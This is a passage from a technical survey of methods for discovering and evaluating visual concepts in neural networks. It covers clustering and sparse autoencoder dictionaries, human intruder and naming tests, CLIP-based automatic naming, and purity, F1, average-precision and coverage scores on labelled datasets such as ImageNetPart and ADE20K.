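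Other entries in large dictionaries combined several concepts. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the entries, and described each of 49,152 entries using about four from a set of 2,304 more basic ones. The entry for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. The basic entries accounted for only 55% of the variation among the original ones.

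The autoencoder learns entries for combinations of concepts because training rewards it for using few entries at once. Six entries are enough to describe three colours and three shapes, but a blue square then needs two of them. With nine entries, one for each combination, it needs only one. A large sparse autoencoder may therefore learn an entry for "stripes with grass", as k-means does when it has more clusters than it needs. Allowing only one active entry per piece, always with an amount of 1, makes the problem the same as k-means.

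Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose the dictionary size that suits the task. They did not test image networks, where the same incentive exists but may be weaker or stronger. Their result is consistent with ACE's three ocean groups, which a smaller dictionary might have combined into one.

### How to test a dictionary

A researcher can check how much a dictionary depends on arbitrary choices by building it several times and matching the concepts:

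1. Change one thing at a time: the random seed, the sample of images or the number of concepts. When testing seeds, choose new starting points for every run.
2. Subtract the mean of the activations from every cluster centre. Directions from an autoencoder need no subtraction if the researcher centred the activations before training.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between every concept in one dictionary and every concept in the other.
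4. Match the concepts one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. The Hungarian algorithm finds this matching without trying every combination.
5. Report how many matches are good as well as the average. In *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, the researchers compared three runs and gave the mean, the median and the share of matches above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

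One-to-one matching becomes misleading when the dictionaries divide concepts differently. Suppose one run finds calm ocean and wavy ocean, while another finds ocean and sky. If both kinds of ocean have a similarity of 0.9 to "ocean" and 0.2 to "sky", one-to-one matching gives an average of 0.55. Matching each concept in the first run to its nearest neighbour in the second, as in *Aligned Training* (2026), gives 0.9. The higher figure correctly reflects that the second run covers both kinds of ocean, but not that it has only one entry for them. Nearest-neighbour matching is better for dictionaries of different sizes, because one-to-one matching must leave some concepts unmatched. Matching in both directions is useful because matching only from the first run to the second would miss that sky has no counterpart in the first.

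Repeating the test on a network with random weights also helps. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), many autoencoder entries for a trained GPT-2 reappeared with a new seed, but hardly any did for a random GPT-2. Some entries for the random network still had plausible explanations, so an entry that people can describe may be an accident of one run.

A group of image pieces could reappear with every seed and every sample without being a natural concept. It may result from how the researcher cut the images, as with a group of thin slivers on grey filler, and could then keep reappearing unless the pieces or the filler change too.

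### When plain clustering is still the better choice

Clustering makes sense when there is little data. ACE's segments for one class are enough to form 25 clusters but far too few to train an autoencoder with thousands of entries. Clustering also suits tasks that need sets of examples, such as Kim and colleagues' importance test. If each piece is instead described as a mixture of concepts, the researcher first has to decide how much of a concept a piece must contain to count as an example.

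Clusters are also easier to inspect, because each has a definite list of members. If most pieces show only one thing, clustering offers these advantages with little loss. One way to check is to fit NMF with the same number of concepts and measure how much the error falls. A drop of a few percent hardly justifies using NMF instead.

When mixed pieces do matter, the researcher can keep the clusters and work out the mixtures afterwards, by fixing V at the cluster centres and solving for non-negative amounts of each. In the opening example, the centres were (0.875, 0.125) for stripes and (0, 1) for grass. The mixed patch is then 0.57 of the stripes centre plus 0.43 of the grass centre, with no error, even though the patch had shifted the stripes centre.

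## Testing whether people recognise the groups, and naming them

A group of image pieces can reappear in every run and still make no sense to people. Researchers check whether a group makes sense by asking people to spot a piece that doesn't belong, pick out further members, or describe the group in words. These tests can give different results because people often recognise a pattern they find hard to describe.

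### The intruder test

In an intruder test, people see several pieces from one group mixed with one piece from elsewhere, and pick the odd one out. They can only guess if the group has no obvious common feature. Ghorbani and colleagues used six images per question, so guessing would be right 17% of the time. Their questionnaire began with four practice questions. Of the other 30, half used ACE's groups and half used hand-labelled concepts from Broden. The 30 participants answered 99% of the ACE questions correctly (14.9 out of 15 on average) and 97% of the Broden questions (14.6 out of 15).

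The questionnaire results are good evidence that the ACE groups it included were coherent, but they barely distinguish ACE's groups from Broden's hand-labelled ones. The averages work out to about 3 wrong answers out of 450 for ACE and 12 for Broden, so a single confusing Broden question could account for the whole difference. ACE also has a built-in advantage because it keeps the 40 pieces nearest each cluster's centre, which tend to look alike, whereas a hand-labelled concept such as "cat" can include many colours and poses.

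The score also depends on the choice of groups and intruders, which Ghorbani and colleagues don't explain. None of ACE's incoherent groups ranked among the five most important for a class, so a questionnaire built from the top-ranked groups would have left them all out. The question is also easy when the intruder comes from an unrelated group. Among five pieces of calm ocean, a tyre is much easier to spot than a piece of wavy ocean would be.

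Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the dictionary is complete, because a dictionary with only one excellent entry, for wheels, would pass. The test also doesn't involve the network's predictions, so people could easily recognise a group of sky pieces even if the network ignored sky.

### Asking people for a word

Ghorbani and colleagues' second experiment also had 30 participants and 15 scored questions. Each question showed four pieces from one ACE group beside four random pieces from the same class, and participants chose the more meaningful set. They chose the ACE group 95.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Taking the random pieces from the same class made the comparison harder than using unrelated images would have. But the experiment still largely tests coherence, because four similar pieces may seem more meaningful than four different ones even if nobody can say what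 they show.

Participants then described the set they had chosen in one word. On average, about 56% used the most common word or a synonym, and 77% used one of the two most common words. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". All 27 probably noticed the same thing, but a detector for "person" should also respond to hands and legs, unlike a detector for "face".

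Agreement on names also depends on which answers the researchers treat as the same. Counting "person" and "face" as one answer would raise agreement on that group from 63% to 90%. *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (2023) used a similar design with 30 people and reported agreement above 91% on every question. Agreement was lower for dog breeds than for other concepts because participants disagreed about which animal the pieces showed. The difference between 56% and 91% may reflect the choice of groups and the treatment of synonyms as much as the quality of the dictionaries.

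### Learning a group from examples or from a description

In *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020) measured recognition and description separately. They showed people ten random images from a group, then two new images, and asked which of the two belonged to the group. The share of correct answers is the group's *learnability*. They then repeated the questions with a short written description in place of the ten images, which gives the group's *describability*. Guessing would be right half the time in both versions.

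The groups were clusters of whole ImageNet photographs, made using two networks trained without class labels, SeLa and MoCo. SeLa forms clusters as it trains. For MoCo, Laina and colleagues ran k-means on the feature vectors. Each network gave 3,000 clusters.

They sorted the clusters by how well they agreed with ImageNet's labels, using the score

1 − H / log 1000

where H is the entropy of the labels, which is higher when a cluster's images are spread more evenly over ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A cluster scores 1 if all its images have the same label. A score of 0.5 means it is as mixed as a cluster divided equally among about 32 classes. Laina and colleagues tested ten clusters from each range of scores, with 60 answers per cluster. The table gives the share of correct answers when the wrong image was a random one.

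| Agreement with labels | MoCo, examples | MoCo, description | SeLa, examples | SeLa, description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 89.8% | 78.3% | 71.8% | 84.2% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 93.8% | 95.0% | 94.2% | 95.3% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 96.5% | 96.5% | 97.2% | 94.3% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 98.8% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 97.0% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 100.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 99.5% | 97.8% | 99.8% | 99.0% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 99.2% | 98.5% | 98.8% | 98.8% |

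People could learn to recognise most of the clusters, including many that mixed dozens of ImageNet classes. A cluster can therefore have a clear visual theme that the class labels don't capture.

For clusters with scores above 0.5, examples worked better than descriptions by at most 3 percentage points. For the most mixed clusters, descriptions did 11.5 points worse than examples for MoCo but 12.4 points better for SeLa. Many of these clusters consisted of blurry or grainy photographs. People shown ten bad photographs of different things may not see what they have in common, whereas people given the description "low quality photo" know what to look for. For ImageNet's own classes, people scored 99.0% with examples and 95.6% with the class name, possibly because some didn't know the rarer names.

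The random wrong images probably make the gap look smaller than it is. The word "volleyball" is enough to tell a cluster of beach volleyball from a random photograph, but not from a cluster of indoor volleyball, and SeLa had separate clusters for the two. Taking the wrong image from the most similar cluster instead lowered accuracy with examples to between 55% and 75%. Even for the MoCo clusters that agreed best with the labels, it fell from 99.2% to 74.8%. Laina and colleagues suggest that 3,000 clusters divide the images too finely, so people can learn a cluster's general theme but can't see where it ends.

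An automated test better shows how much a description leaves out. Laina and colleagues used each description as a web search, took ten images from the results and recorded which cluster SeLa assigned each one to. With descriptions written by people, SeLa assigned 18% of the images to the right cluster and ranked that cluster among its top five for 34%. A random choice among the 3,000 clusters would be right 0.03% of the time, so the descriptions conveyed a lot, but seldom enough to identify the exact cluster. Some of the errors must come from the search engine, or from differences between web images and ImageNet. Still, it makes sense to keep example images beside every name in a dictionary, and to leave a group unnamed if people can learn it but can't describe it.

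### Automatic naming

Naming thousands of groups by hand takes a long time, so Laina and colleagues also automated the descriptions. They used a captioning program to describe every image in a group, then chose the caption most similar to the group's other captions and least similar to captions from other groups. This rules out vague captions such as "organism". The automatic descriptions came within 6 points of the human ones in every row of the table above, and did better in a few.

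Newer methods mostly rely on CLIP, which is trained to give an image and its caption vectors that point in similar directions in one shared space. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, used this to name the entries of a sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP's image vectors. Each entry is a direction v in the shared space, so they compared it directly with the text vector t(w) of every word w in a list of 20,000 common English words, and chose the word with the highest cosine similarity, cos(v, t(w)), as its name. The names included "turquoise", "fog" and "asleep", and the images for "asleep" showed sleeping animals of several species.

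Rao and colleagues asked 22 people to rate 15 entries, of which five matched their names closely, five moderately and five poorly. For each entry, people saw the twelve images that activated it most, four from each of three datasets, and rated how consistent the images were and how well the name fitted. Entries from the autoencoder generally scored higher than single CLIP units named with CLIP-Dissect. But the images became less consistent as the match got worse, and those for the poorly matched entries often had no clear theme, so a low similarity between an entry and its name is a useful warning. The ratings are probably somewhat high, since people saw only the strongest examples.

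Rao and colleagues also tested the names on scene photographs in which people had marked 102 attributes. They used these attributes as the word list and compared the predicted attributes with the marked ones. Matching names to discovered concepts gave a Jaccard index (intersection over union) of 18.3%. This was slightly below the 22.0% from using CLIP to search for each known attribute directly, but above the 15.7% that an earlier method had achieved in a similar test.

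The same technique works for k-means if the clusters consist of CLIP vectors, because the cluster centre can take the place of v. The vectors of a network such as Inception-V3 have no matching text vectors, so they need an extra step. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) describes one that would suit any cluster, because it requires only a list of the group's members. The method trains a linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors to separate the group's images from all others, then applies it to the text vectors of 20,000 words and uses the highest-scoring word as the name. But the name then reflects what CLIP recognises in the images, which may differ from what the original network responded to. If Inception-V3 had grouped some pieces by their rough texture and most of them showed dogs, CLIP might well return "dog".

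*CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) improves the names of very specific entries. In its Matryoshka autoencoder, early entries learn broad patterns and later ones add detail. A later entry may encode only what distinguishes a leatherback from other turtles, so the word nearest to it may have nothing to do with turtles. CFM finds broader "parent" entries that are nearly always active in the same patches, and adds their vectors to that of the specific entry before searching for a word.

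People rated just over half of CFM's entries as mostly or completely consistent. This result is more modest than ACE's 99%, but probably more realistic, because it covers about 1,000 entries with five raters each. To check the names, Wittenmayer and colleagues had people describe entries in one or two words, then measured how close in meaning these descriptions were to CFM's names. CFM's names were much closer than names drawn at random. This is a weak test, because even an inaccurate name, such as "dog" for a group of wolves, would be closer than a random word. Wittenmayer and colleagues acknowledge that naming still needs improvement.

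### What can go wrong with a name

Clustering lets researchers discover groups without a list of concepts, but matching the groups to words requires one. Rao and colleagues' autoencoder, for example, had separate entries for arch bridges and suspension bridges, but both got the same name from the list. When they added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the list, each entry got the right name. When they removed "bridge", the names became "prague" and "lisbon", two cities with well-known bridges. The groups stayed the same throughout, so anyone who looked at the images would notice the mistake, but someone who saw only the names might conclude that the network had learned to recognise Prague.

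Longer lists help only up to a point. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) names each feature by the words that activate it most, from a list of 98,619. One feature responded to images of British currency, buildings and food, but its top words were mostly names of cities, so taking the top word would have labelled a banknote with the name of a city. *ConceptScope* (2025) uses no list and instead has GPT-4o, a language model that also accepts images, write a short description of the images that activate a concept most. The description can still be wrong if those images share something that the rest of the group lacks.

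A mixed cluster can also get a name with a high score. Suppose the vector for "dog" is (1, 0) and the vector for "grass" is (0, 1), and a cluster contains 70 pieces of dog and 30 of grass. Its centre is (0.7, 0.3), which has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with "dog" and 0.39 with "grass". The cluster is automatically named "dog", and the high score gives no sign that 30% of the pieces show grass. A perfectly uniform cluster scores only 0.87 if the list has no exact word for it and its centre is at an angle of 30° to the nearest word. The score measures how close the centre is to a word, so a high score doesn't mean that the pieces belong together.

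Some names fail because each concept gets the closest match from a list of words, even when that match is poor. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses Rao and colleagues' method but adds a check that each name is valid. In one version of its autoencoder, 140 concepts passed. A concept that fails may still be meaningful, because the list may not include the right word.

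A researcher can test a cluster's name by generating or collecting new pictures of the named concept, passing them through the network and seeing whether they land in that cluster. This adapts a check that Ji and colleagues used for single units. Alongside their human study, Wittenmayer and colleagues used a weaker check, in which a language model judged whether the named concepts were present in an image. A vague name such as "outdoors" could pass that check for many images without describing what the entry responds to.

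### How to run a fair test

The groups in the test should be a random sample of the whole dictionary, including unimportant and odd-looking groups. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), which studied text instead of images, ran its intruder test on every concept that each method had found. A test that uses a sample needs enough groups as well as enough people. If 18% of a dictionary's groups were incoherent, a random sample of 15 would miss all of them about 5% of the time, and adding participants would not reveal them. A sample of 60 would have about the same chance of missing every incoherent group if only 5% of the dictionary's groups were incoherent.

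Each group should appear in two versions, one with the pieces nearest the centre and one with pieces drawn at random. If people are much less accurate with the random pieces, the pieces nearest the centre misrepresent the group. This comparison is especially important for ACE-style dictionaries, where the random pieces should come from the full cluster, before it is cut to 40 pieces.

The wrong answers offered should come from the same class, and some should come from the most similar group. Others should be easy to rule out, because comparing people's scores on the easy and similar ones helps identify the problem. If people fail even with easy wrong answers, the group is probably incoherent. If they fail only with similar ones, the group may be fine, but the dictionary may have split one concept in two, as with calm and wavy ocean.

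People also need a way to say that they see no pattern. The 72 participants in the study in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) could answer "None" in the intruder test, which counted as wrong, and could write "no pattern" when asked for a name. Adding a few sets of random pieces shows how often people invent a pattern where there isn't one. Hand-labelled groups are a useful comparison because they do have a pattern, provided they have the same number of pieces, cut out in the same way.

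To test names for the groups, one set of people can write the names and another can use them to pick out a group's images from those of similar groups. People in the second set shouldn't answer many questions about the same group, because they may learn to recognise it from the images and no longer need the name. Laina and colleagues allowed each person only one question per group per day when testing descriptions. The same questions work for automatically generated names, so a researcher can compare these directly with names written by people.

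## Measuring match and coverage against human-labelled dictionaries

A dictionary can lack half the things people would have listed, even if they recognise every group in it. To find such gaps, researchers compare the groups with images in which people have already marked parts or objects. Researchers use these labels only to test the clustering. They usually report how well the groups fit the labels (match) and how many labels have a group that fits (coverage). A dictionary can do very well on one and very badly on the other.

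### Scoring a small dictionary

Suppose photographs of cars give 100 patches. People have labelled 40 of them "wheel", 30 "window" and 10 "plate" (for number plates). The other 20 show road and have no label, because road wasn't on the list. Clustering returns five groups:

| Cluster | Wheel | Window | Plate | Unlabelled road | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| B | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
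| C | 0 | 26 | 4 | 0 | 30 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| E | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |

A cluster's *purity* is the share of its patches that have its most common label. It is 1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.5 for E. Across the whole dictionary, 22 + 18 + 26 + 18 + 4 = 88 of the 100 patches have their cluster's most common label, so the purity is 0.88 if "unlabelled" counts as a label. If only the three named labels count, the most common label in D is "plate", with 2 patches, and the dictionary's purity drops to 0.72. The drop comes entirely from D, which is as coherent as B but doesn't match any of the named labels.

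Purity also ignores how much of a concept a cluster captures. A dictionary that put every patch in its own cluster would have a purity of 1 and be useless. The F1 score takes both into account. It is the harmonic mean of *precision*, the share of the cluster's patches that have the label, and *recall*, the share of the label's patches that are in the cluster. If n is the number of patches that the cluster and the label share, this works out as

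F1 = 2n / (patches in the cluster + patches with the label)

The best cluster for "wheel" is A, with a precision of 1, a recall of 22/40 and an F1 of 44/62, or 0.71. Cluster C has an F1 of 0.87 for "window". The best F1 for "plate" is only 0.44, from cluster E.

*Coverage* is the share of labels that at least one cluster matches well enough, so a coverage figure means little without the threshold for a match. If a match requires an F1 of at least 0.7, the dictionary covers two of the three labels. At 0.75 it covers only one, because "wheel" no longer has a match.

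"Wheel" scores poorly because k-means split the wheels between clusters A and B. Merging them gives a cluster with all 40 wheels and 2 windows, and raises the F1 from 0.71 to 0.98. Purity stays at 0.88, so it can't be used to detect the split.

One-to-one matching penalises a split just as heavily. Once A is matched to "wheel", B gets no credit, although 90% of its patches are wheels. This is harsh if the two clusters show wheels from different angles. The alternative is to give every cluster its most common label and pool the clusters that share a label before calculating F1. "Wheel" then scores 0.98 without any merging. But pooling removes every penalty for splitting, so 100 clusters of one patch each would score perfectly. Calculating both scores is useful because a large gap between them suggests that concepts have been split.

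*Average precision* (AP) does not depend on where a cluster ends. To score A as a wheel detector, we rank all 100 patches by their distance from A's centre. At each wheel, we calculate the share of patches so far that are wheels, then average these shares over the 40 wheels. If the 22 patches in A come first and the 18 wheels in B come next, the AP is 1. If the 60 other patches come between A and B, it is 0.70. Splitting the wheels into two clusters therefore lowers AP little or not at all when the clusters lie next to each other. A random ranking scores about 0.4 here, the share of patches that are wheels, and would score far less for a rare label.

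### The vehicle parts of 2015

Wang and colleagues used average precision (AP) to test their clusters from VGG-16 on six kinds of vehicle. A patch counted as a detection if its feature vector was close enough to a cluster's centre. The detection was correct if the middle of the patch lay near the labelled position, for example within 56 pixels, a generous margin equal to a quarter of the height of a 224-pixel image. Each part got the score of whichever cluster detected it best.

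Wang and colleagues started with existing labels from PASCAL3D+, a collection of vehicle photographs with roughly ten *keypoints* per object, such as headlights and the corners of windshields. They merged the left and right versions of each keypoint, because a patch is too small to show which side of the car it comes from, and dropped keypoints that rarely occurred. Dropping the rare ones probably made the test easier, since k-means tends to miss rare patterns.

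The clusters were compared with single filters and with a supervised linear classifier trained on feature vectors taken at the labelled keypoints. The classifier's score indicates how much information about the parts the vectors contain. On cars, the mean AP was 0.38 for single filters, 0.45 for clusters and 0.58 for the classifier. On trains, the scores were lower, at 0.25, 0.30 and 0.49 respectively.

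The clusters' advantage over single filters is fairly solid, because the filters had more chances of a good match. For each car part, Wang and colleagues took the best of 512 filters but the best of only 176 clusters. The gap between clusters and supervision varied widely between parts. Wheels scored 0.92 with clusters and 0.97 with supervision, whereas headlights scored 0.41 and 0.76. VGG-16's vectors evidently contain enough information to find headlights, but k-means did not produce a cluster centre that matched them well.

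Viewing angle accounted for some of the errors. Wang and colleagues divided the test cars into five viewing angles and took the score from the best angle for each keypoint. The mean scores rose to 0.58 for single filters, 0.67 for clusters and 0.78 with supervision. Choosing the best of five angles raises any score somewhat, but a rise of about 0.2 for all three methods suggests that each recognises parts better from some angles than from others.

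About ten labelled points per vehicle are too few to show what most of the clusters represent, so Wang and colleagues had people label the same ImageNet photographs much more densely. They called the result ImageNetPart. The table shows mean AP for five of the vehicles on both sets of labels.

| Vehicle | Keypoints, clusters | Keypoints, supervised | ImageNetPart, single filters | ImageNetPart, clusters |
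|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Motorbike | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Bus | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Bicycle | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Aeroplane | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

Few car parts scored close to the mean of 0.53. Nine of the 35 parts scored between 0.92 and 0.97, and the other 26 between 0.18 and 0.60. Coverage is more informative than the mean. If an AP of at least 0.3 counts as a match, the clusters covered 29 of the 35 parts and single filters covered 13.

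However, the labels suited the clusters. Wang and colleagues defined each part as a single visual pattern, often tied to a viewing angle. For example, one "part" of a car was the side mirror, side window and side body together, as seen from the left. Few people would list such regions if asked to name the parts of a car. *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), a later account of the dataset, describes the labelled regions as 100 pixels square, the same size as the patches that the clusters describe. On cars, the clusters' mean rose from 0.45 on keypoints to 0.53 on ImageNetPart, while that of single filters fell slightly. The design of the labels may explain some of this.

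The clusters outnumbered the labelled parts by at least four to one, so scores based on the best cluster for each part leave most of the clusters untested. The surplus clusters mostly responded to several similar parts or to background, and a few matched nothing identifiable. In the example of 100 patches, D is like the background clusters. It would count as a failure only because nobody had labelled the road.

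Several clusters can also correspond to the same part, but scoring only the best one ignores the others. In 2017, Wang and colleagues let groups of clusters vote on where a part was. This method detected parts significantly better than the supervised linear classifier, which had outperformed single clusters. The dictionary therefore contained more information about parts than the scores of its best clusters reflect.

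### What the labels cost

ImageNetPart covered roughly 10,000 images and took about six times as many labels as the keypoints. Wang and colleagues first listed parts for each vehicle. They then gave the labellers a one-sentence description of each part and example photographs with the part marked, and the labellers drew a box around the part in every image.

Even this carefully made list grew between 2015 and 2017, from 35 parts to 39 for cars and from 17 to 31 for aeroplanes. By 2017 it was called VehicleSemanticPart and had 133 parts across the six vehicles. Coverage is a share of the list, so the same clusters could score differently on the longer version. *DeepVoting* (2017) reports that the dataset has 4,549 training and 4,507 test images. At the original rate of about 1,700 images per class, covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes would mean labelling about 1.7 million images, more than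 ImageNet's whole training set.

A researcher with less time can still measure purity, or how consistent the clusters are, by looking at 20 patches from each of the 176 car clusters, which takes 3,520 judgements. Measuring recall takes much more work, because someone has to find all the wheels, including those in the wrong cluster. Coverage depends on recall, so it is the part of the test that needs densely labelled images.

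### Sixteen thousand clusters on ADE20K

In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) ran a similar test on a much larger scale. They used DINOv3, a vision transformer trained without labels, and took 256 patch vectors from each image. They built every dictionary from ImageNet patches, using 100 million of them for k-means. They then tested each dictionary on 151 classes, such as "person", "road" and "toilet", from ADE20K, a collection of photographs in which people have outlined objects and surfaces. They did not use ADE20K's labels to build the dictionaries, but they did use them to choose the best layer for each method and the best autoencoder.

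Their measures differ from those in the example. For purity, they took only the 16 patches that activate an entry most and calculated the share with the same label. For coverage, they chose the entry that best predicted each class and counted the class as covered if that entry's AP was at least 0.3. The table's Semi-NMF is a version of NMF that accepts negative activations.

| Method | Purity | Coverage |
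|---|---|---|
| k-means, 16,384 clusters | 0.795 | 0.026 |
| PCA | 0.612 | 0.079 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Plain sparse autoencoder | 0.748 | 0.264 |
| Matryoshka autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.405 |
| Matryoshka autoencoder with TopK | 0.788 | 0.576 |

K-means had higher purity than both the plain autoencoder and the best variant, but it covered only 4 of the 151 classes. The plain autoencoder covered about 40 and the best variant 87.

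Much of this happens because k-means splits a class across many clusters. With 16,384 clusters, a class that fills 1% of all patches would fill about 164 clusters of average size. Each cluster could contain only that class and still hold less than 1% of it. K-means also gives each patch a nonzero score for only one cluster, so a person patch in a neighbouring cluster scores zero, the same as a patch of sky. The cluster's AP then can't rise much above its tiny recall. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by ranking patches by their distance from the cluster's centre, so patches just outside the cluster still rank above distant ones.

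The k-means entry that best predicted "person" in Beattie and colleagues' evaluation responded to roads. This may only reflect the scoring, rather than a complete failure to represent people. If hundreds of small clusters each contain a few of the people, no single cluster helps much to predict the class, and the choice of the "best" one is almost arbitrary.

An autoencoder can activate several entries for the same patch, so a broad entry for people can coexist with narrow ones for faces or sleeves. Matryoshka training encourages this by making the first entries reconstruct the image's activations on their own. Coverage rose from 0.264 to 0.405 with Matryoshka training, and to 0.576 when the autoencoder also used TopK.

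This is strong evidence that any one of the 16,384 k-means clusters rarely corresponds to an ADE20K class. It is much weaker evidence that k-means failed to separate people from everything else, because Beattie and colleagues did not pool clusters that shared a label. They also reported only one value of K. Running k-means with a few hundred clusters, or cutting a hierarchical tree at several levels, would show how much of the gap comes from splitting classes across clusters.

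The network affected the scores as much as the method did. The best kind of autoencoder had a coverage of 0.092 instead of 0.576 when Beattie and colleagues trained it on Perception Encoder, a network that learned from images paired with text. A low score can therefore mean that the network doesn't separate the classes in the way the test requires, even if the dictionary describes the network well.

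### Why one class is easier than all of them

At the same threshold of 0.3, Wang and colleagues' clusters covered 83% of the car parts, while k-means covered 2.6% of the ADE20K classes. But the two tests involve different tasks. Wang and colleagues clustered one class at a time, using photographs cropped to the vehicle, so a wheel detector only had to tell wheels from other car parts and a little background. A detector for all of ADE20K has to reject walls, trees, furniture and everything else.

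In such a large collection, even a small error rate produces many wrong patches. In the example, cluster A contains 22 wheel patches and nothing else. If the researcher adds 9,900 patches from other kinds of photographs and 1% of them land in A, the cluster gains 99 wrong patches. Its precision falls from 1 to 0.18, although its centre hasn't moved.

Clustering one class also concentrates the dictionary on that class. Wang and colleagues had 176 clusters for cars alone, while 16,384 clusters spread over ImageNet's 1,000 classes give an average of about 16 per class. Those clusters are also unevenly distributed, because k-means tends to split whatever is most common, which across all classes may be grass or sky. A shared dictionary can, however, use one entry for the wheels of cars, buses and bicycles, instead of a separate entry for each vehicle.

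Another difference is that ImageNetPart labels parts of objects, while the ADE20K classes in this test are mostly whole objects and surfaces. A cluster of car wheels would be a success on ImageNetPart but a poor match for "car" on ADE20K, because most patches of a car don't show a wheel.

### Rare parts of fish

Beattie and colleagues also trained the best kind of autoencoder on 56,300 photographs of fish and tested it on 4,600 others in which people had outlined ten body parts. It covered seven of the ten parts, with a mean AP of 0.543. Parts that filled more patches had a higher AP, and rare parts were substantially harder to recover. Beattie and colleagues conclude that finding rare structures may require more data, a sample that contains more of them, or a different algorithm.

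The pattern fits what k-means does with small groups, so rare concepts seem to be a problem for both methods. But ten body parts is a small sample, and AP is biased towards common labels. A random ranking scores about 0.2 for a part that fills 20% of the patches and about 0.01 for one that fills 1%. Some of the trend would therefore appear even if the autoencoder represented every part equally well. Calculating AP as though every part were equally common would remove this effect.

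### How good is the yardstick?

Ramaswamy and colleagues examined hand-labelled dictionaries, and their results give reasons to distrust a low match score. They explained the same network, a ResNet-18 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, with two parts of Broden: 19,733 images from ADE20K and 10,103 from Pascal, a collection of everyday photographs. Any difference in the explanations therefore had to come from the labelled images.

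Network Dissection gave 60 of 123 units very different names when it used ADE20K than when it used Pascal. For example, it named one unit "pool table" with ADE20K and "horse" with Pascal. The score for the other dataset's concept usually fell below the 0.04 threshold for a name, so these units were not simply responding to both concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues also fitted a concept activation vector in each dataset for 32 concepts that were reasonably common in both. Each vector separated its concept well within its own dataset, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1.

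They suspect that the datasets' different contents are responsible. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20K images. They recommend testing on labelled images similar to those the network was trained on. Beattie and colleagues departed from this by building their dictionaries on ImageNet and scoring them on ADE20K. Every method in their main comparison reconstructed activations less accurately on ADE20K than on ImageNet. The relative error of k-means, for instance, rose from 0.508 to 0.618.

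Labelled concepts can also be hard to detect from a network's features. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict Broden's concepts from the feature vectors of a scene-classifying ResNet-18, then compared their scores with the network's scores for its own classes. They used normalised average precision, which treats every concept and class as equally common. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. On a dataset of birds, it was 2.3% for labelled attributes and 65.9% for species. One explanation of "bathroom" relied on toilets, showers, countertops, bathtubs and screen doors, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself.

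It seems odd to explain a class by concepts that the network detects less reliably than the class itself, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to the concepts. All the scene network's layers were trained to recognise scenes, while the concepts were detected with only a linear classifier on features learned for ImageNet. Using features from a scene network made no significant difference, but these had not been trained on the concepts either. The results show that many labels are hard to read linearly from the features, and cluster centres and concept directions also use the features linearly.

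A missing cluster is only weak evidence against the clustering if a supervised detector for the same label also fails. Anyone measuring coverage can check for this by first training a supervised detector for each label, as Wang and colleagues did. For the "side" keypoint of a car, for example, the best cluster had an AP of only 0.18, but the supervised detector reached only 0.30.

### How many entries people can use

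High coverage is easier to reach with a large dictionary, but people may not be able to read one. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with 125 people, using explanations that added up the importance of labelled concepts. Participants marked which concepts were present in a photograph, then guessed which of four classes the network had predicted.

| Explanation | Concepts recognised when present | Median time per image | Predictions guessed correctly |
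|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| 10 example images | not asked | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

More concepts made the task slower and the marking less accurate, but people guessed the prediction about equally well with 8 concepts and with 32. The recommended limit of 32 is based mainly on what participants preferred. When they could choose between explanations with 4 to 64 concepts, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6% chose 64. Nobody did the main task with more than 32, so the study can't show where performance breaks down. The participants had little background in machine learning, and a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list.

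Concepts barely helped, since ten example images led to almost as many correct guesses in less time. This is another reason for a clustered dictionary to show the pieces in each group, which hand-labelled explanations often omit. It also suggests calculating coverage for the 20 or 30 entries that people will see, because a dictionary with 16,384 entries may cover 87 classes even if its 30 most important entries cover none of them.

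### Concepts learned together with the task

*Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* also compares learned concepts with human-defined ones, but its method, LCBM, trains a new classifier instead of explaining an existing one. The classifier is built on top of a fixed network and classifies images through a small set of concepts, which are learned at the same time. The researchers matched these concepts one-to-one with the labelled ones and calculated the average F1.

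| Dataset | LCBM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, odd or even | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Handwritten digits, addition | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Skin lesions | 0.58 | 0.58 |
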